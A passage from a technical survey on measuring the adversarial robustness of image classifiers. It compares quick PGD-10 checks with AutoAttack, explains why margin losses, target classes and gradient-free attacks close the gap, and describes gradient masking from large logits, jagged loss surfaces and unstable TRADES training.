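These figures are calculated rather than measured. Melis and colleagues did not time PGD-10, so the first row scales the time for APGD-CE by the number of queries. PGD-10 uses 21 queries (ten forward passes, ten backward passes and one more forward pass to classify the result), compared with 196 for APGD-CE. On these assumptions, the full suite takes about 300 times as long as the quick check.

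A real run would take somewhat less than 57 days because the model is less robust in the early epochs, so more images drop out of the cascade. If developers used only 1,000 images per epoch, the full suite would take just under six days, still more than 30 times as long as PGD-10 on all 10,000. Running the suite once on the finished model takes less than seven hours, so developers usually save it for the end.

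### Whether FAB-T and Square Attack are worth the time

On the three adversarially trained models, FAB-T and Square Attack took about three quarters of the total time. Together they broke one additional image out of 1,000 on the XCiT-L12 and none on the other two. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, they broke no additional images on any of the three models. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only APGD-CE and APGD-T on standard robust models, and the full suite when developers suspect obfuscated gradients.

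This shortcut can overstate robustness. The sparse ResNet-18's robust accuracy was 24.4% without Square Attack and 13.5% with it. FAB-T did not lower the accuracy even here, so the whole drop came from Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

The recommendation is reasonable for comparing many similar models, but the evidence for it is narrow. An attack that breaks no additional images in a sample of 1,000 could still break up to about 0.3% of all images, which matters when two models differ by a few tenths of a point. All the tests used CIFAR-10, which Melis and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. On handwritten digits, Croce and Hein found that Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four attacks. It reduced the accuracy of the digit classifier from Mądry's group to 88.56%, while APGD-CE and APGD-T each left it at 90.57%. That model had ordinary adversarial training, so developers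 following the recommendation might well have left Square Attack out.

Another reason for FAB-T's poor results is that it runs after APGD-T. FAB-T is a strong attack, and on its own it matched APGD-CE on the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, but APGD-T has already broken most of the images that FAB-T can break.

Developers may not know that a model has misleading gradients until they run an attack that doesn't need gradients, such as Square Attack. Running it on a small sample takes little compute and can reveal a large effect. If Square Attack would break an additional 10.9% of images, as on the sparse ResNet-18, the chance of seeing no such image in a random sample of 100 is $0.891^{100}$, or about 1 in 100,000. But if it would break only 0.2% more images, developers would need about 1,500 images for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

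### What a fixed suite can miss

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and sometimes more computing time is enough to lower it. One example is a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide for attacks. AutoAttack reduced one such model's accuracy to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%, which means that more than half of the images that had withstood AutoAttack were not robust.

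Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. The warning is useful, but it cannot detect a weakness that all four attacks miss.

Adaptive attacks are designed for one particular defence. Suppose a model rounds its pixel values before classifying the image. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it gives PGD no useful direction. An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth function when computing gradients. AutoAttack has no such replacement, because its designers could not know which defences people would build. Because the suite is fixed and public, developers can also keep adjusting a defence until AutoAttack fails, which may produce a model that resists these four attacks but not others.

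The maintainers of RobustBench deal with this partly by limiting which models they accept. According to version 1.1.1 of the documentation by Croce and colleagues, a classifier must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.
- It does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.

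Models that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without being much more robust. RobustBench evaluates qualifying models with the full version of AutoAttack, and the sample CIFAR-10 submission covers all 10,000 test images. Adaptive attacks are optional but welcome, particularly where AutoAttack has printed a warning. Anyone who finds a lower robust accuracy can submit it for the ranking.

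The rule against randomness excludes some recent work. Habibi and colleagues built a classifier whose internal state starts at random values, so they used a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradient computations at each step. They measured a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10, higher than the 73.71% of the top model in the RobustBench documentation. But they say the two protocols differ and use RobustBench figures only as context. Their model would need to be tested against other strong attacks, designed for its kind of randomness, before anyone could call it more robust.

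For models that meet the conditions, heavier attacks have often lowered robust accuracy only slightly below AutoAttack's result. In an early version of RobustBench's ranking, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, five CIFAR-10 models had a lower robust accuracy in their developers' own tests than under AutoAttack, but only by 0.01 to 0.06 points. In one case, the developers used a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image, and the result was 0.03 points lower. AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks use at most 1,900 steps per image. This is good evidence that a longer gradient search would find few adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses on such models, but a different kind of attack could still find more.

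## The usual gap of a few points and where it comes from

For most adversarially trained image classifiers, a quick check with PGD-10 gives a robust accuracy a few percentage points higher than AutoAttack does. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the gap is often five to seven points. Most of it comes from the loss that PGD maximises, while the small number of steps usually accounts for only about one point.

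### The gap as a sum

Suppose a training log shows the PGD-10 accuracy on a set of validation images $V$, and the developers want to know the true robust accuracy $R$ on the test images $T$. Write $R_A(S)$ for the accuracy under attack $A$ on the images in $S$. The difference splits into six parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{PGD-10}}(V)-R(T) ={}& \big[R_{\text{PGD-10}}(V)-R_{\text{PGD-10}}(T)\big] && \text{different points}\\
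&+\big[R_{\text{PGD-10}}(T)-R_{\text{long}}(T)\big] && \text{too few steps}\\
&+\big[R_{\text{long}}(T)-R_{\text{margin}}(T)\big] && \text{the loss}\\
&+\big[R_{\text{margin}}(T)-R_{\text{multi}}(T)\big] && \text{too few targets or restarts}\\
&+\big[R_{\text{multi}}(T)-R_{\text{suite}}(T)\big] && \text{a single kind of attack}\\
&+\big[R_{\text{suite}}(T)-R(T)\big] && \text{what the suite misses}
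\end{aligned}
$$

"Long" means PGD with the cross-entropy loss and many more steps. "Margin" means a similar search with a loss that compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class. "Multi" adds several target classes and starting points, and "suite" is the full suite. The four middle lines add up to the evaluation gap because each figure in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so cancels.

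The difference due to the two sets of images can be positive or negative, while the part that the suite misses can never be negative. The other parts are usually positive but can be negative, because one attack replaces another instead of being added to it. Their sizes also depend on the order in which they are measured. If a better loss has already broken an image, that image isn't counted toward the effect of extra target classes.

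Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the error differently, into parts due to the choice of loss, the search method and the set of allowed changes. The third part comes from changes that a person would hardly notice but that fall outside the chosen budget, and it can be very large. One of their adversarially trained models kept 56.5% accuracy under all their $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but only 3.5% when they also allowed changes whose total size over all pixel values was limited (an $\ell_1$ budget). The sum above leaves out this third part because it defines robust accuracy for one stated budget.

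### Different points

Developers often choose a checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on validation images and then run AutoAttack on the test images, as Li and colleagues did. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) also reports choosing checkpoints by PGD-7 accuracy on a validation set. This is a sensible way to select a model, but the difference between the validation and test figures reflects a change of images as well as a change of attack.

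With 1,000 validation images and 10,000 test images, the difference between two accuracies near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone. Stopping PGD after ten steps instead of running it longer usually raises measured robust accuracy by less than that.

The gap is harder to interpret when the quick check uses training images. Luo and colleagues trained an ImageNet model with the SGLR method, and its accuracy under PGD-10 was 19.7 points higher on training images than on test images. On the test images, its accuracy was 5.1 points higher under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack. Comparing PGD-10 on training images with AutoAttack on test images would therefore show a gap of almost 25 points, with about four fifths of it due to the images rather than the weaker attack.

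### Too few steps

The first few steps of PGD do most of the work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, measured the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model after each step, with a tuned step size:

| PGD steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 65.51% | 52.80% | 46.74% | 44.89% | 43.84% | 43.43% | 43.19% |

The second step lowered accuracy by almost 13 points, and the seventh by only 0.24. By then, 86.9% of the pixel values had reached the limit of the perturbation budget, so the attack could enlarge the perturbation only a little more.

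The same pattern continues after ten steps. Luo and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with eight different methods. Going from PGD-10 to PGD-50 lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points, mostly between 10 and 20 steps. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the drop was 0.2 to 0.8 points.

A better search with the same loss doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues replaced the sign function with the raw gradient and let the stored perturbation move beyond the budget, clipping it only when they ran the model. With seven steps, this lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points on each of four CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the step size is extremely small, and warn against judging an attack by its number of steps.

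### Why another loss helps more than a thousand steps

Addepalli and colleagues tested one ResNet-18 with a range of attacks. They had trained it with their own variant of adversarial training, and all the attacks below used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1000, cross-entropy | 1,000 | 1 | 56.15% |
| PGD-50, cross-entropy | 50 | 1,000 | 55.37% |
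| MD, margin loss | 100 | 1 | 51.47% |
| GAMA-PGD, margin loss | 100 | 1 | 51.40% |
| GAMA-MT, margin loss with target classes | 100 | 5 | 50.90% |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 20, plus Square Attack | 50.88% |

PGD-50 took up to 50,000 steps per image and still left 55.37% of the images correctly classified. GAMA-PGD took 100 steps and left 51.40%. GAMA-PGD therefore closed 4.75 points of the 5.27-point gap between PGD-1000 and AutoAttack with a tenth of PGD-1000's steps.

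The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\nabla_x(z_i-z_y)$, explains why. Each term points towards one wrong class, and the attack follows the probability-weighted average of these terms, even though only one wrong class has to score higher than the correct one to fool the model.

Suppose the correct class has a probability of 45%, its strongest rival 25%, and two or three weaker classes share the rest. To make the arithmetic simple, let there be three of them with 10% each. If raising one pixel value slightly would help the strongest rival at a rate of 0.4 but set each of the three others back at a rate of 0.5, the gradient for that pixel value is

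$$0.25\times 0.4 - 3\times 0.10\times 0.5 = -0.05.$$

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it lowers the pixel value by a full step, which is the wrong direction for reaching the strongest rival class. More steps don't correct this, because every step follows the gradient of the same loss.

Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example. Xia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy network that sorts pairs of numbers into three classes. With their weights, take the input $(-0.5,\,0.4)$, whose correct class is the first, and let the attacker change each number by up to 0.1:

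| Input after the attack | Correct class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-0.4,\,0.3)$ | 37.6% | 25.2% | 37.2% | 0.978 | correct |
| $(-0.4,\,0.5)$ | 38.0% | 23.5% | 38.4% | 0.967 | wrong |

The point $(-0.4,\,0.3)$ has the highest loss within the budget, but the network still classifies it correctly. The network misclassifies the other point despite its lower loss, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

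With ten classes, a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 doesn't determine whether the model's prediction is correct. Below 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction must be right. It must be wrong above 2.30, because the correct class then has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class has more.

Xia and colleagues saw the same thing in a real network. They ran PGD on an adversarially trained VGG-16, an older type of image classifier, and found that some failed attacks had raised the loss as much as some successful ones. In the ten failed attacks with the largest rise in loss, the probability had spread over several wrong classes without any one dominating.

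A margin loss avoids this problem. The usual form, which Carlini and Wagner introduced and which goes by the name C&W, is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. Its gradient depends only on the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, so the other classes can't change the attack's direction. This benefit is separate from the one described for APGD-T, whose loss also keeps working when the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to zero. Ordinary adversarially trained models are rarely confident enough for the gradient to shrink that far. Their cross-entropy gradients are usable but often point in an unhelpful direction.

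On the 43 models that Croce and Hein used to compare APGD with ordinary PGD, average robust accuracy under their best version of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the C&W loss. APGD with cross-entropy gave 54.00%. Changing the loss lowered the average by 4.4 points, and switching to APGD's improved search lowered it by 0.8. Some of these models had misleading gradients, so the average benefit of the C&W loss is probably larger here than it would be for ordinary adversarial training.

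### The 2020 survey and the role of target classes

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran it on 49 models without random components and compared the results with the robust accuracies their developers had published. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for all but one. The difference exceeded ten points for 13 models, most of which had special weaknesses. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, 16 differed by less than six points, typically by about three.

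The survey is history now, because newer models are much more robust. It is still useful for separating the parts of the gap, since it gives the result of each attack on its own. These are four of its ordinary CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | First reported | APGD-CE, 1 run | Untargeted APGD with DLR loss, 5 runs | APGD-T, 9 targets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
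| Rice and colleagues | 58% | 57.00% | 55.72% | 53.43% | 53.42% |
| Wong and colleagues | 46.06% | 45.90% | 46.64% | 43.22% | 43.21% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 54.04% | 53.10% | 53.08% |

(The budget for TRADES was 0.031, marginally below 8/255.)

The published accuracies were 2.9 to 4.6 points higher than those under AutoAttack. Part of this gap came from weaker attacks with cross-entropy, since APGD-CE alone lowered the accuracies by 0.2 to 2.3 points. The size of that part is uncertain because the developers had used different attacks and some had tested only a subset of the images. Switching from APGD-CE to AutoAttack on the same images lowered accuracy by another 0.7 to 3.6 points.

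A margin loss doesn't always help by itself. The untargeted attack with the DLR loss broke more images than APGD-CE on the models of Rice's group and TRADES but fewer on the other two, even though it had five runs instead of one. An untargeted margin attack follows whichever wrong class is currently strongest, which may not be the easiest one to reach. APGD-T, which targets one class at a time, lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 3.4 points more than the untargeted version did, although its extra runs may explain part of this.

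Experiments by Xia and colleagues also suggest that trying many targets matters. Their adversarially trained model was 62.3% accurate under PGD with cross-entropy and a budget of about 6/255. They then used 22 versions of the loss, 20 of which targeted a particular class, and attacked the model both directly and through four other models. The best single attack lowered accuracy to 60.9%, but the model classified only 56.5% of the images correctly under every attack. Most of the drop therefore came from combining attacks that succeeded on different images.

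How much of the gap comes from the loss and how much from the targets depends on the model. On Addepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18, GAMA-PGD removed most of the gap without using target classes, and GAMA-MT, which uses them, lowered accuracy by only another 0.5 points.

Other kinds of attack added little on these models. After APGD-T, the rest of AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.24 points on the model from Mądry's group and by 0.01 or 0.02 on the other three. When Xia and colleagues added adversarial examples from four other models to a direct PGD attack with cross-entropy, accuracy fell by at most another 0.4 points.

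Nobody can measure exactly what AutoAttack misses, but stronger attacks can give a lower limit. When Addepalli and colleagues added another multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack on four WideResNets, robust accuracy fell by only a further 0.01 to 0.02 points. This is reassuring for models of this type, but the true gap could be larger because the added attack also follows gradients and may miss the same images.

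### Cheap attacks that close most of the gap

The simplest improvement to a quick check is to replace cross-entropy with a margin loss. It adds almost no computing time, because each step still takes one forward and one backward pass.

GAMA-PGD (GAMA stands for guided adversarial margin attack) goes somewhat further. It maximises the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. In the early steps, it also rewards large changes from the model's output on the original image, which gives the attack a more useful direction.

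Addepalli and colleagues ran GAMA-PGD with 100 steps on nine ResNet-18 models from different kinds of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 0.17 to 0.60 points higher under GAMA-PGD than under AutoAttack. Their results for 16/255 are less consistent. For one model on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they list 48.66% under GAMA-PGD and 31.78% under AutoAttack, which is either a misprint or a serious failure of GAMA-PGD. Developers who rely on GAMA-PGD should therefore still run a full attack suite at the end.

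A 100-step attack needs about as many passes through the network as APGD-CE, so it would take about 12 minutes for 10,000 images on the WideResNet-28-10 that Melis and colleagues timed. On 1,000 images, GAMA-PGD would take about as long as PGD-10 on the whole test set.

Running GAMA-PGD on 1,000 images takes the same time as running PGD-10 on 10,000. GAMA-PGD usually overestimates the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack by less than one point, compared with about five for PGD-10, but the smaller sample raises the standard error from 0.5 points to about 1.6. GAMA-PGD on the smaller sample is therefore better for estimating how robust the model is, while PGD-10 on the larger one may still be better for comparing two nearby checkpoints.

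Several other attacks come even closer to AutoAttack but take longer. On the same ResNet-18, ODS, which chooses random starts to produce varied model outputs, lowered accuracy to 50.94% with 100 runs of 100 steps. GAMA-MT lowered it to 50.90% with five runs and about a twentieth of the computation. APGD-CE followed by APGD-T, the shortcut that Melis and colleagues recommend, would have come within 0.24 points of the full suite on the four models from the 2020 survey.

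### Whether the quick check ranks methods correctly

A quick check that overestimates every model by five points would still put them in the right order. Luo and colleagues tested eight training methods on three datasets, with the same type of network throughout. Their CIFAR-10 results were as follows, in order of PGD-10 accuracy:

| Method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | C&W | AutoAttack | Evaluation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
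| HICAT | 61.87% | 61.11% | 56.59% | 54.56% | 7.31 |
| DHAT | 60.49% | 59.87% | 55.27% | 53.10% | 7.39 |
| UIAT | 58.66% | 58.05% | 54.11% | 52.17% | 6.49 |
| CFA | 57.87% | 56.64% | 54.60% | 51.85% | 6.02 |
| AWP | 57.80% | 57.07% | 54.82% | 51.90% | 5.90 |
| SGLR | 57.53% | 56.66% | 54.28% | 52.07% | 5.46 |
| FSR | 56.69% | 55.51% | 53.93% | 51.74% | 4.95 |
| MART | 56.25% | 55.45% | 52.26% | 50.67% | 5.58 |

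HICAT is the paper's own method and DHAT is its predecessor. The others are earlier variants of adversarial training. For example, MART gives more weight to misclassified images, AWP also perturbs the model's weights, and CFA treats each class differently.

The same three methods rank at the top under both attacks, and the same two at the bottom. AutoAttack reverses the order of CFA, AWP and SGLR, but these three are within 0.35 points of each other under both attacks. On CIFAR-100 only MART and FSR swap places, and on ImageNet the two rankings are identical.

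Each dataset has 28 pairs of methods, which makes 84 comparisons. PGD-10 and AutoAttack rank the methods differently in four of them. In all four, the two methods' AutoAttack figures are within 0.22 points of each other. Of the 11 pairs that are this close, PGD-10 ranks seven correctly, which is not much better than chance. It ranks the other 73 pairs correctly.

The C&W attack comes much closer to AutoAttack's figures but doesn't rank these models any better. It disagrees with AutoAttack on six pairs, mainly because it places UIAT below three methods that score slightly lower than UIAT under AutoAttack. The ranking depends on how much an attack's error varies from model to model, so a small error that varies can distort it more than a large error that is similar for every model.

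PGD-10 is less reliable for measuring the size of an improvement. On CIFAR-10, HICAT leads MART by 5.6 points under PGD-10 and by 3.9 under AutoAttack. DHAT leads UIAT by 1.8 points under PGD-10 and by half as much under AutoAttack.

There is also a more serious reversal between HICAT and a combination of DHAT with CFA. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, reported the combination in the paper that introduced DHAT. Several people worked on both papers, and the figures for the older methods are identical, so the two don't provide independent evidence about those methods. But the shared figures make it reasonable to compare the new ones:

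| Dataset | DHAT with CFA: PGD-10 | HICAT: PGD-10 | DHAT with CFA: AutoAttack | HICAT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.67% | 61.87% | 54.05% | 54.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.67% | 37.29% | 30.93% | 31.24% |
| ImageNet | 48.27% | 47.91% | 42.45% | 42.85% |

On all three datasets, the combination scores higher under PGD-10 and HICAT scores higher under AutoAttack. Each difference is less than one point, but a developer who used only PGD-10 would have picked the less robust of the two best methods every time.

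Rankings become much less reliable when each group uses its own attack. In the 2020 survey, the reported robust accuracy was 58% for a model from Rice and colleagues and 56.30% for one from a group led by Alayrac. AutoAttack reversed that order, with 53.42% for the first model and 56.03% for the second. The quicker APGD-CE, applied to both models, gave the same order as AutoAttack, with 57.00% and 60.17%. A quick attack applied to every model can therefore be more useful for ranking than published results from different attacks.

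Even a common attack can rank models wrongly when one of them was trained with an unusual method. A model by Ding and colleagues had 50.12% robust accuracy under APGD-CE, more than five points above the model from Mądry's group. Its accuracy was only 41.44% under AutoAttack, 2.6 points below the Mądry group's model.

### Why some training methods gain more under PGD

In the table for the eight methods, the larger gaps of HICAT, DHAT and UIAT come from the change of loss between PGD-50 and the C&W attack. Going from PGD-50 to C&W lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 4.6 points for HICAT and DHAT and by 3.9 for UIAT, but by only 1.6 to 3.2 for the other five. From C&W to AutoAttack, these three methods lost about two points, no more than most of the others.

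HICAT, DHAT and UIAT all alter some images to make the model more confident in the correct class, then train it to give similar outputs for attacked images. This affects the probabilities of all the classes, which determine the direction of the cross-entropy gradient. The model may then resist an attack that follows this gradient without a comparable increase in the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results, but no experiment here tests it directly. On ImageNet, where the models were trained with only two PGD steps, the three methods had about the same gap as the others.

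Label smoothing may have a similar effect. It trains the model to give the correct class less than full probability and to divide the rest evenly among the wrong classes, so the strongest rival has less influence on the cross-entropy gradient. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that increasing smoothing from 0.2 to 0.4 on a WideResNet-34-10 raised PGD-10 accuracy from 57.31% to 57.63% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 53.00% to 52.71%. These differences are small enough to be chance. Milder smoothing improved both figures, so the technique can also make a model somewhat more robust.

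Weaker training attacks have a clearer effect. The same researchers tested a method that stops the training attack soon after it fools the model, instead of always running all ten steps. On a ResNet-18, with three different schedules, the method raised accuracy on ordinary images by three to four points and lowered PGD-10 accuracy by less than one. AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points, more than twice the drop under PGD-10, so PGD-10 alone understates how much robustness the method loses.

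A margin-based check would probably have detected this. Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models at 8/255, one with the same early-stopping method and one with ordinary adversarial training. The early-stopping model was 0.6 points behind under GAMA-PGD, close to the 0.4-point gap under AutoAttack.

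## When the quick check is badly wrong

PGD-10 sometimes overestimates robust accuracy by tens of points instead of the usual five to seven. The main cause is gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't lead the attack to nearby adversarial examples.

Adversarial training can unintentionally produce a model on which the quick check is badly wrong. Training measures the loss at whatever perturbation the training attack finds. An update to the weights can lower that loss by making the model more robust or by making the attack worse at finding adversarial examples, and the training loss doesn't show which happened. The risk is greatest when the training attack has only one step, but it also exists with ten.

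### Very large logits

Very large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient round to exactly zero, a problem that APGD-T's loss avoids. A small but nonzero gradient does little harm, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry.

If the correct class leads its strongest rival by 20 logits, the rival's probability is about $2\times10^{-9}$, which single precision can represent. But the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, so the attack loses the part of the gradient that would lower that class's score. With a lead of 200, the rival's probability would be about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in single precision is about $10^{-45}$, so the probability rounds to zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. Ten steps and a thousand steps both give the model's accuracy on images with a little random noise.

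In their 2020 survey, Croce and Hein found a model for which the quick check was badly wrong. Atzmon and colleagues had trained it on CIFAR-10, and it classified 81.30% of the test images correctly without an attack. APGD-CE, the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack, lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the full suite lowered it to 40.22%. APGD-CE therefore missed adversarial examples for more than 39% of the test images.

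One test of this explanation ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images, first with the original logits and then with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack hardly worked. Dividing the logits brought the measured robust accuracy much closer to the true value. Dividing by a positive constant never changes which class has the highest score, so an adversarial example for the rescaled model also fools the original. Developers who suspect this problem can repeat a quick check with the logits divided, which takes one more short attack for each constant.

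The model's developers had published a robust accuracy of 43.17%, only three points above AutoAttack's figure, so they must have used an attack that worked despite the large logits.

Large logits can also appear in very simple classifiers. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained on images from voting ballots, with two classes. After training, two of the networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, and their gradients were zero during the attack. The researchers traced this to the limits of floating-point numbers and got round it with a modified version of the DLR loss. (The original DLR loss needs at least three classes.)

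### A jagged loss surface

Gradients can also be large but useless. A gradient describes how the loss changes at the current point, while a PGD step moves some distance away. If the loss surface has many small ripples, the local slope is a poor guide to the direction in which the loss rises overall.

A one-dimensional example shows how small the ripples can be. Let $\delta$ run from −1 to 1, where 1 is the full budget, and let the loss be

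$$L(\delta) = \delta + 0.01\sin(1000\,\delta).$$

The loss rises by 2 from one end of the budget to the other, and the ripples add or subtract at most 0.01, which would barely show on a plot. But the slope is $1+10\cos(1000\,\delta)$, which varies between −9 and 11 and is negative at about 47% of all points. An attack that follows the sign of the slope therefore moves the wrong way almost half the time, so more steps help only a little.

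Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found extremely large spikes in the loss surface of a recent defence. The defence, which doesn't need adversarial training, adds random noise to several copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network with a rule called CrossMax. The researchers plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one towards an adversarial example and one at right angles to it. When they fixed the random noise, the surface became much smoother but still had a local minimum that could trap an attack.

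They then built a stronger attack in stages, with a budget of 8/255 on 100 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, using gradients from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% |
| Best of this and an adapted APGD attack | 10.9% |

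Here even the full suite was wrong by about 50 points. The largest single drop came from removing CrossMax, the combination rule, while computing the attack, which shows that CrossMax was hiding adversarial examples, not preventing them.

A test from earlier work would have revealed the problem. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, and then runs the original attack. A sound attack should succeed on nearly all the images, but this one succeeded on only 60%. The test checks the attack separately from the model's robustness, but retraining a layer makes it too slow to run after every epoch.

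Errors in an attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. This happened in an earlier version of the same evaluation, where a bug let the perturbations exceed the budget. The researchers now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original model.

Random noise and unusual combination rules are obvious causes of gradient masking, but it can also occur without them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a classifier with an extra convolutional network in front of it. The whole model is differentiable, yet PGD with 50 steps and five restarts barely worked against it. Developers therefore can't rule out masking just by looking at a model's list of layers.

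### Extreme cases in the AutoAttack survey

Several other models in Croce and Hein's survey had gaps of 30 points or more between APGD-CE and AutoAttack. These are four of the most extreme CIFAR-10 cases:

| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD with untargeted DLR loss | Square Attack | AutoAttack | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
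| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |

(The budget was 0.031 for the first model and 8/255 for the others.)

The model of Pang and colleagues had no robustness, although APGD-CE left almost all its accuracy intact. They also trained a version with adversarial training. Its accuracy was 57.07% under APGD-CE and a more ordinary 43.48% under AutoAttack, but the gap between the two was still more than twice the usual one.

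Changing the loss made the biggest difference in all four cases, which suggests that the cross-entropy gradient caused the failures, although the survey does not trace each one to a cause. The last two models also lost another 10 to 13 points between the untargeted DLR attack and the full suite, so a better loss alone would not have given an accurate figure.

The k-winners-take-all model had a different problem. Its output can jump when the input changes slightly, so gradients were unreliable for every attack that used them. The model's accuracy was still 39.99% under APGD-CE, and FAB-T did not cause a single misclassification. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44%.

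### The instability of TRADES

These extreme models used unusual designs or training methods, so a developer might expect trouble. Li and colleagues found the same kind of error in some TRADES training runs but not in others with identical settings.

TRADES trains the model on this objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

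Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$. The left-hand term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unperturbed image. The KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x+\delta)}$, measures how far the attack moves the class probabilities, and is zero if they don't move. $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. If the training attack fails to find a harmful perturbation, the KL term is close to zero and does little to change the model.

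Li and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-100 with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the images, among other things. The runs fell into two groups:

| Runs | PGD-10 | Gap to AutoAttack | AutoAttack (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 4.3 points | about 20% |
| Unstable | 27.6% | 14.7 points | about 13% |

They selected checkpoints with PGD-10 on validation images and ran AutoAttack on test images, so the gaps include some sampling error, but not enough to explain a ten-point difference.

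The unstable runs scored about three points higher under PGD-10 but about seven points lower under AutoAttack. A developer who used the quick check to choose between the two kinds of run would therefore pick the less robust one. In the eight-method comparison described earlier, PGD-10 misranked only methods that were nearly equal, but here it reverses a large difference.

The error was also common. At one setting, seven of ten seeds gave unstable runs. With only ten runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If it is near 70%, there is a 91% chance that at least one of two trained models is unstable. A developer who trains two and keeps the one with the better PGD-10 score is more likely to end up with an unstable model than one who trains only one, even though training a second model usually protects against a bad run.

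Three training settings affected how often the problem occurred:

- Smaller batches made instability more likely.
- So did a larger learning rate.
- A lower $\beta$ also increased the risk, and with $\beta=1$ all ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable.

Instability was more likely on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Smaller batches and larger learning rates make the weight updates noisier, which may help push a model into a state where the training attack fails. A low $\beta$ gives the KL term less influence on the weights, so the model may be less likely to leave that state. These explanations fit the results, but the counts of unstable runs don't prove them.

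The effect of $\beta$ matters for other studies. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which used about seven years of processor time to compare architectures, pre-training and training methods, set $\beta$ to 1 throughout. This was to avoid giving TRADES an advantage over ordinary adversarial training, which has no such setting to tune. The study used larger images and a different set-up, and its results don't show that the models were unstable. Still, anyone who trains TRADES with $\beta=1$ has good reason to test for masking.

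### The first-order stationary condition

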